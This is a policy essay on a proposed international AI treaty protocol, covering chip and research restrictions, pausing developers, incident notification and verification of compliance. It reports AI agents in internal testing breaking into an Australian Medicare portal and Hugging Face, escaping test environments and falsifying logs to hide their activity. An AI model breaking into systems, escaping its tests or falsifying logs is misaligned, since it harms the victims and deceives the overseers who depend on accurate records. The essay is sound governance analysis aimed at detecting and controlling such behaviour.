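Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each state must bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities it has declared. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the duty would reach far beyond the AI companies. Owners would keep their chips, although some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Chip factories could keep producing AI chips only if they were monitored, and operators would have to switch off any chips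 whose use the technical body could not verify.

Article VIII restricts research, which none of the other three drafts does directly. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training a model across many unmonitored sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Efficient chips matter because a data centre that uses them needs less electricity and is easier to hide. The technical body would class each activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that researchers could do it under monitoring. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal.

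Without this article, better methods would gradually undermine the compute limits. Scher and colleagues point out that AI systems need far more data than people to learn the same things, which suggests much better methods exist. Someone might also find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs few chips. The compute-cap treaty would instead lower its limits as methods improve.

General methods would be hard to separate from specific applications. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a paper about machine translation. Because translation is a specific application, the work might well have looked harmless under Article VIII, and the researchers would have had no reason to report it. Five years later, ChatGPT was using the same design.

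Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish prohibited work and contain accidental discoveries. The technical body could have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and could monitor where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few researchers are relevant. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical papers and raised this to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. The estimate is rough because not everyone named on such a paper is a researcher and the companies have kept hiring. It also leaves out the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, any of whom might make the discovery that the article is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler method, used in the 1990s, when an international centre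 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

The remaining articles deal mostly with verification, disputes and later changes. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows inspections at short notice. Article XI sets deadlines for answering complaints, and Article XII authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits are still low enough. Articles XIV and XV cover amendments and withdrawal.

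### How the conditional treaty would pause a developer

If a company planned a training run above the conditional treaty's compute threshold, accredited private auditors would check the company's security and risk management. A national AI safety institute or another public body would test the model during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. The cloud provider would report how much compute the company used.

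The institute could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set limit. The developer would list the hazards, describe how each could cause harm and give evidence that its safeguards are good enough. In the short term, the evidence might be test results showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers hope to use mathematical proofs later, but no one can yet produce one for a frontier model.

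If the institutes were not convinced, the state would have to make the company pause. The proposal doesn't specify what would end the pause, or whether the company could use the partly trained model during it. A company could exploit the gap on use by declaring the training finished and running the model internally, so the duty to pause should cover use as well as training.

Other countries would also find it difficult to trust the findings. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may only be able to run the most sensitive tests on models developed in its own country. American officials would then judge American models, Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, and each side would have to accept the other's verdict. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. This shows that allies can test models together when companies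 volunteer, but joint testing would be much harder with a rival government and an unwilling company.

### Objections to the duties

The most obvious objection to Article VIII is that it would stop people from doing and sharing science. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions could be narrow, with little effect outside AI. They cite the American rule that information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. But it is unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The episode suggests that information is hard to keep secret once many people understand a subject, and far more people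 understand machine learning than ever understood hydrogen bombs.

If the parties can't agree to ban research into more efficient training, the protocol could still require researchers to report, before publication, any method that cuts the computation needed for training by, say, a factor of five. The research could continue, and the parties would have time to lower the compute limits before everyone could use the method.

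Strict duties would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would stay in use and that specialised systems could keep improving. Their reply is weaker if general-purpose models are the best tools for science, because a hospital would then want the kind of system that the agreement stops.

Even some people who favour a treaty worry that a government that tracks chips, inspects training data and monitors researchers' jobs could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict sensitive exports, and that narrow powers, openness and international control would limit abuse. They also think the present course is more dangerous, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison persuades only people who expect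 superintelligence fairly soon. For everyone else, the monitoring is a definite drawback, and in an authoritarian state nobody could rely on the safeguards. The agreement's offer of asylum to whistleblowers would help a few people who managed to leave the country.

Strict rules could also protect the leading companies from competition. A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and secure buildings, but a new one may not be able to. The conditional treaty reduces this problem by exempting developers below the threshold. A halt would make it worse, because companies could keep selling the large models they had already trained, while nobody could legally train a rival. This isn't among the objections Scher and colleagues answer, but their agreement would let people keep using models whose weights developers have already published, which would give the leading companies some competition.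 States could also regulate prices or require companies to license their models on fair terms during the halt.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose a state hosts one frontier developer, which trains its models partly at home and partly in a data centre abroad. The state's safety institute finds that the latest model, still in training, can design dangerous viruses. A weak clause might read:

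> Each Party shall endeavour, as appropriate to its national circumstances, to encourage developers to assess and reduce severe AI risks.

The government could comply by sending the company a letter, which would need no new law or staff, and it would still have kept its promise if the company ignored the letter. Any one of the terms "endeavour", "as appropriate" and "encourage" would be enough to excuse inaction. The clause would not stop this training run, but it might still be worth having in a framework convention, where it could justify later talks.

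A medium version would create a duty of effort:

> Each Party shall have in force laws that forbid anyone within its jurisdiction to train or operate a frontier AI system without a licence, and that empower a national authority to halt such work immediately. Each Party shall exercise due diligence in enforcing these laws.

Before ratifying, the state would have to pass a licensing law and hire people who understand frontier models. Doing this to regulate a single company would be expensive, so a small state might share a regulator with its neighbours. The regulator could order the company to stop a training run, but it would also decide whether the finding justified a halt, and it would be under pressure to protect the country's only frontier developer. If an engineer secretly continued the run abroad after being told to stop, the state would not be in breach as long as it had supervised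 the company properly.

A strong version would remove that choice:

> Each Party shall ensure that, within 24 hours of an international finding of unacceptable risk, all training and operation of the system concerned stop on its territory and at any facility used by a company organised under its laws. No Party may invoke its national law to justify a failure to comply.

The state would now be responsible for the result. It would need a tested way to cut off the company's computing power at home, and an agreement with the country that hosts the foreign data centre. If a court suspended the order, the state would still be in breach. It would also have to let an international body decide what happens to what might be its most valuable company, and many parliaments would refuse to allow that.

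A drafter could require states to use due diligence to find dangerous projects and to ensure that those they find are stopped. No government can guarantee that it will discover every hidden training run, so it would be unreasonable to require more than due diligence in the search. Once a dangerous system has been identified and located, the government can have its power cut and should be held responsible if it doesn't.

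## Notifying other states of serious incidents

A government that cuts the power to a dangerous AI system at home may be too late to protect other countries, because the system may already have broken into their computers. The government would then have to warn those countries.

States would probably accept this duty before any other in the protocol, because it doesn't stop companies from building anything and each state receives warnings in return for giving them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In the same week, leaders of 20 other countries and the European Union called for shared methods of reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS had already listed incident reporting among the emergency measures that states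 should agree on. None of these statements obliges anyone to report incidents, and a binding clause would have to be much more precise.

### The nuclear model

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and the news came out two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive dust. States adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September. It took effect on 27 October, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's circular of the same name (1986). It could take effect so quickly because it needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing.

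Any notification clause has to answer six questions, and the convention answers them as follows.

| Question | Answer in the 1986 convention |
|---|---|
| What is an incident? | An accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and could affect safety in another state |
| Who reports it? | The state responsible for the facility, including one that a private company runs |
| To whom? | The states that it may physically affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which informs the rest |
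| How fast? | "Forthwith" |
| With what content? | Time, place and type of accident first, then the likely cause, the expected course and any protective measures |
| What help follows? | Prompt answers to affected states' questions, where practicable |

States adopted a companion treaty on emergency assistance at the same session.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to notify others "forthwith", but a government could spend two days checking its facts and still claim to have complied. The convention doesn't specify what level of radiation is significant for another state, so the government where the accident happened makes the first judgement. Its list of facilities doesn't include nuclear weapons, and states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list but don't have to. A state can also opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins.

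The convention's most serious gap for AI is that it sets no deadline for a company to tell its own government about an incident. Neighbouring countries can detect a large release of radiation themselves, as Sweden did, but when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the developer may be the only one who notices.

Other parts are worth copying. Each state must have a contact point that is always available. The duty to notify covers harm that may happen as well as harm that has happened. A state only has to share the information it has so far, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished.

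### The Medicare breach under a 72-hour clause

Suppose that the United States and Australia had both joined a protocol with this clause:

> Each Party shall notify any affected Party of a serious AI incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

The EU's data protection law gives companies the same 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator.

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to Australia's parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was on 18 June in the United States and early on 19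 June in Australia.

OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

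Whether anyone broke the 72-hour clause depends on whose knowledge starts the clock.

| The clock starts when | The 72 hours end | Delay by 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 21 June | 81 days |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 14 August | 27 days |
| OpenAI finishes checking the facts | Three days after the company is satisfied | Possibly none |
| The US government learns of the breach | Three days after it learns | None until it learns |

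The clause as written starts the clock when a state learns of the incident, because its parties are states. If OpenAI had never told the US government, the United States could have complied with the clause without telling Australia anything. Starting the clock at the break-in would be unfair, since nobody knew about it then. Starting it when the company has finished checking would let the company set its own deadline. OpenAI blamed the gap between discovery and notification on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is sensible, but a month is too long if an intruder could be using the same hole in the meantime.

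The 72 hours should therefore start when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has happened, and should cover both steps. The company might have 24 hours to tell its government, which would have the remaining 48 to tell the affected state. National law would have to impose the company's deadline. It should also require companies to review their agents' activity promptly, because OpenAI took 54 days to find this breach, and a company that never looks won't have grounds to report one.

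It is less clear that the breach was serious enough. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The non-public material it did access included aggregate statistics and internal file names. This case would fall well below California's threshold for a catastrophic incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about where the threshold should be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to another country's websites would be a likely trigger on its own.

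Unlike Chan's test, Triolo's would cover the Medicare breach, which makes it better for an early warning. The breach did little damage mainly because the portal held no patient records, and the same behaviour could have done much more harm on a hospital's network. The threshold for a warning can be far lower than for a ban because a warning places so little burden on states.

A low threshold for notification could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents in the week before the Medicare news, according to ITPro. The protocol could require a written notice within 72 hours for any unauthorised entry into another state's systems, and an immediate call if the AI system is still active or lives are at risk.

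The United States would have had the duty to notify, because OpenAI is an American company that the US government can regulate. The nuclear convention's rule would lead to the same result, because it covers the activities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control. If the agent had been running in a data centre in Norway, Norway might also have had to give notice, and one notice could have satisfied both duties. Australia could also have had something to report, because if other governments used software with the same weakness, it would have been the first government able to warn them.

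The content of OpenAI's email was better than its timing. It explained how the model got in, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A first notice should also confirm whether the system is still running and whether it has left copies of itself behind. The help that follows should include the agent's logs and engineers who can interpret them, because the victim may not have the expertise. If the notice had gone to a contact point with staff on duty, as the nuclear convention requires, Australia could have started work on 10 September.

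### Incidents during internal testing

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in internal testing, so a notification clause that covered only AI systems on the market would miss both cases. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The Hugging Face case might also fall outside a clause limited to harm across borders, since both companies are American. But other states had good reason to want to know about it, because similar agents could attack them next. One of OpenAI's agents had entered the Australian portal a month earlier, though nobody knew it yet. The protocol should therefore require a notice whenever a frontier system escapes its test environment or evades its operators, even if no foreign computer is involved. The notice could go to all parties in summary form.

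A company may honestly report the wrong facts if its own agents have falsified the logs it relies on. This is a reason to let states correct a first notice without penalty.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose later escapes, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them.

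### The channel between the United States and China

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from talks between the American and Chinese governments near San Francisco in 2023. A meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Interest revived in May 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

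In September the United States and China agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

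Neither official text defines an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term includes a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI, and who would answer the call.

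The comparison with 1963 is a little unfair. That year's agreement created the hotline for use "in time of emergency" without defining an emergency, and the American and Soviet leaders still found it useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. A definition becomes necessary when governments have a duty to use the line. The two countries added such a duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel could develop in the same way, but eight years would be far too long to wait for a duty to notify.

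Model theft could be hard to cover in the definition of a serious incident. Other states would need to know about the theft, but if American officials suspected Chinese hackers, they would be reluctant to tell China what they knew. The protocol could let a state leave out details that would reveal its investigation, as long as it warned the others that the model had been stolen.

The government receiving a call may not believe it either. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how one government would assure another that an AI agent in the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A state that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. The caller would be more convincing if it reported the intrusion before the other side found it, shut the agent down at once and handed over logs that the victim could compare with its own.

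Even a good bilateral channel would not have helped Australia. The protocol would have to extend the notification duty to every party, perhaps with the existing channel as the fastest route between the two main developers.

### Secrets and blame

A useful notice may reveal how a company tests its models or how a government's defences failed. It can also help criminals if it describes a weakness that nobody has fixed. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US–China channel would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The affected state should therefore get the technical details, while other parties get a summary until that state has fixed the problem. The nuclear convention similarly lets a state provide information in confidence. No notice needs to include a model's weights or training methods.

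Blame may be a stronger reason for silence. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce that would consider, among other things, whether a crime had occurred. Companies might conclude that they would have been better off saying nothing. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $R$ in fines and lost business, and outsiders have a probability $q$ of discovering an incident it hides. If it then pays the same cost plus a penalty $P$ for hiding it, reporting is cheaper when

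$$R < q(R + P), \quad \text{or} \quad P > R\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If reporting costs $40 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty must exceed $120 million. If leniency halves the cost of reporting, a penalty above $60 million is enough.

Aviation has used this kind of leniency for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither the confidentiality nor the waiver covers accidents or crimes.

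For near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, an AI protocol could copy aviation's practice of removing names from reports. This would give less protection than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and an expert could often guess which one had written a report. Confidentiality also can't work for an actual break-in, since the victim needs to know whose system got in and whom to ask for help. In those cases, national law could bar prosecutors from using the notice as evidence but let them investigate the break-in by other means. IBTimes UK reports that President Trump's AI task force has discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal repercussions. A similar rule for AI developers would help only if it were limited to those that reported on time, because a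 company that expected immunity whenever it came forward could wait to see whether anyone found out.

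## Verifying compliance

When a company hides an incident, the victim may still notice the damage. But a secret training run harms nobody while it is under way, so other states would have to look for it. Without a way to do so, each party would have to trust the others to keep their promises.

### What the parties must check

The parties have to check where the large computing sites are, what runs on them, whether developers have tested their models, and whether the model weights are secure against theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists the ways a state could cheat. It could hide a data centre, run something secret at a known one, give a false account of a declared run, or openly declare a run that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices.

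A sensible cheat picks the easiest route, so the chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four chances:

$$P \approx \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4).$$

If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden site but only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a secret run at a known one, $P$ would be about 30 per cent, and better satellites would not raise it.

Inspectors have to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it uses. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties put encrypted data into a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. It allows the company to keep its weights secret and the institute to do the same with its test questions.

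Security is harder to check because nobody can prove that a file has never been copied, but inspectors can at least check the precautions. According to a report described in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, every new American AI data centre is vulnerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests preventing weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If the site could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model over the network, while ordinary text answers would still fit within the limit.

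### Methods that need little new technology

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need. Access matters because a state can turn inspectors away, while satellites can observe it without its consent. The times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

| Method | Time to prepare | What the inspected state must allow | What it can miss |
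|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Reporting by owners | Chips that owners leave out |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Nothing | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year | Visits to data centres | Sites they don't know about |
| Permanent monitoring of entrances | Under 2 years | Foreign cameras or staff on site | What the chips are computing |
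| Monitoring device fitted beside each chip | 2 to 3 years | Temporary access to every chip | Chips without the device |
| Chips that prove their location by signal timing | 2 to 4 years | Secure chips with an internet connection | Chips whose secret key someone has stolen |
| New AI chips with built-in monitoring | 3 to 5 years | Shared scrutiny of chip designs | Older chips |

Each state would begin by declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and any training run above the threshold. This would give inspectors specific claims to test, since a declaration alone does not prove compliance. The United States has little domestic reporting to build on. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers is "effectively dead", as is a 2025 rule on how companies store model weights.

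Chip makers' records would help show whether a declaration is complete. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If the parties tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the protocol took effect. That search will be larger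 the longer they go without a registry.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. But some searching is unavoidable if a million chips are missing.

Satellite images can help verify compliance at the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, where images can show cooling towers, substations and rows of backup generators. Images of two such sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, contradicted some of what the companies had announced. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even a small state could afford to check a few sites. But the images do not show how many chips are inside or what type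 they are. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

Once inspectors are inside, they can compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Determining what the chips are computing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not be combined efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit on outside connections might have to be strict enough to prevent some legitimate work, such as generating video.

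People who know about a violation can report what cameras can't record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready. They can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project with a thousand staff is more likely to leak than one with 20, and an engineer in an authoritarian state takes a far greater risk by talking than one elsewhere.

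National intelligence agencies can search without permission, but other governments may not be able to check their claims. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the basis of intelligence about weapons that did not exist. An intelligence report should therefore be able to trigger an inspection but should not count as proof of a violation.

### Two hidden training runs

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. If the training uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days, or $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, each chip performs

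$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 32,000 chips, while one of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take about 320. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling bring the total to about one kilowatt per chip.

| | Run of $10^{26}$ FLOP | Run of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 | 320 |
| Electric power | 32 MW | 0.32 MW |
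| Price of the chips | About $1 billion | About $10 million |
| Would satellites notice the site? | Probably | No |
| Would electricity records? | Probably, if the utility cooperates | Very unlikely |
| Would chip sales records? | Probably | Only if they cover nearly every chip |
| Would a whistleblower or spy? | Perhaps | Less likely, since fewer people would know |

The answers about satellite detection rest mainly on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Cooling seems to explain the difference. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container. Intelligence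 agencies may be able to find smaller sites than Clymer could.

Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A load of 0.32 MW is about what a large supermarket uses, and millions of businesses use a similar amount.

All this assumes that the state does not try to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. A state could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a year, the larger run would need only about 8,000 chips and 8 MW, just below the size that Clymer's classifier could recognise. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed. If they cut the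 computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in little more than a year.

States could verify a duty to declare runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP fairly well with existing methods, at least for now. Verifying a ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would require tracking almost every chip. A million missing chips would be enough for about 30 runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP or 3,000 at $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues propose a 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters, which would help because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. But to enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find clusters far too small to notice from outside.

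### Checking what the chips compute

A state that can't hide a data centre might misuse one it has declared. To guard against this, inspectors could ask the operator for a record of everything its chips did. They would rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the recorded chip-hours and check whether enough were missing for a secret run.

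At a large site, even a small gap in the accounting could hide a training run. A site with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, about 1.1 million would remain, which is enough for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP (about 700,000 chip-hours). A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 70 million, more than the whole site could provide. As with hidden sites, the method works far better for a high threshold than for a low one.

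Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch every kind of cheating. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on devices. Security features inside the chips could keep a signed record of the chips' work. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use for comparison with the declared work.

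Built-in features would give the clearest view, but existing chips probably aren't secure enough to resist a government that owns them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel also reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of technology similar to what verification would use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million would cost about $600 billion.

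Fitting separate devices beside existing chips would be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The device could be simpler than an AI chip, and so easier for both sides to inspect. But the inspected state would worry that the device was spying on it, and the inspectors would worry that the state had tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same published design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

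*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. So far the effort has been small. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended what was apparently the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A protocol signed soon would have to rely on chip records, inspectors and informants at first, and add the devices later.

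### How earlier treaties verified compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It aims to detect if a state diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount it considers enough for one bomb, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready to use. An AI protocol needs a detection goal that also specifies an amount and a deadline.

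The IAEA used to concentrate on the sites that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit other places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002 and that IAEA inspections followed. Iran did not have an additional protocol in force at the time. Inspectors of AI data centres would similarly need tips from outsiders and the right to follow them up.

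The IAEA is also a weaker precedent because the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. An AI protocol would have to require inspections in the United States and China, the AI equivalents of the nuclear powers.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023. In a normal year, they also visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection. AI resembles the chemical industry in that private companies own most of the sites and the same equipment has harmful and harmless uses. The convention's inspectors therefore negotiate what they may see, and a company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

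Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another party's territory. No party has ever done so, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might prompt the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The inspected state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors could still find traces of a chemical after that delay, since these can last for weeks, but the operator of a data centre could delete a model in minutes. An AI protocol would need much faster access and records that the operator can't alter unnoticed.

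The best precedents for inspections between rival great powers are the American and Soviet missile treaties. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, each could inspect the other's sites at short notice, at first 20 times a year and later 10, and keep inspectors continuously outside one of the other's missile factories. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, also allowed continuous monitoring. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year, and the two sides carried out 328. But Russia stopped them in 2022, amid the conflict over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections depend on consent, which the host can withdraw when relations are at their worst.

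Inspectors could monitor the gates of a chip factory much as they did those of a missile factory. Missiles were easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors mostly had to count them. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing, because the same chip can be used lawfully or unlawfully.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and other states that suspected a violation had no right to investigate. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, described the programme after defecting in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. An AI treaty that relies on trust could be violated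 in the same way. The case also shows that a very large workforce can keep a secret for years, which is a reason not to rely mainly on whistleblowers.

States later negotiated inspections for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and its work on biological defence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research explaining that biology was such a hard case because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, whereas a missile silo is large and has one purpose. Frontier AI is in between, because its data centres are large but can be used for almost anything.

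### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that it is hard to detect and changes fast, and that experts disagree about its dangers.

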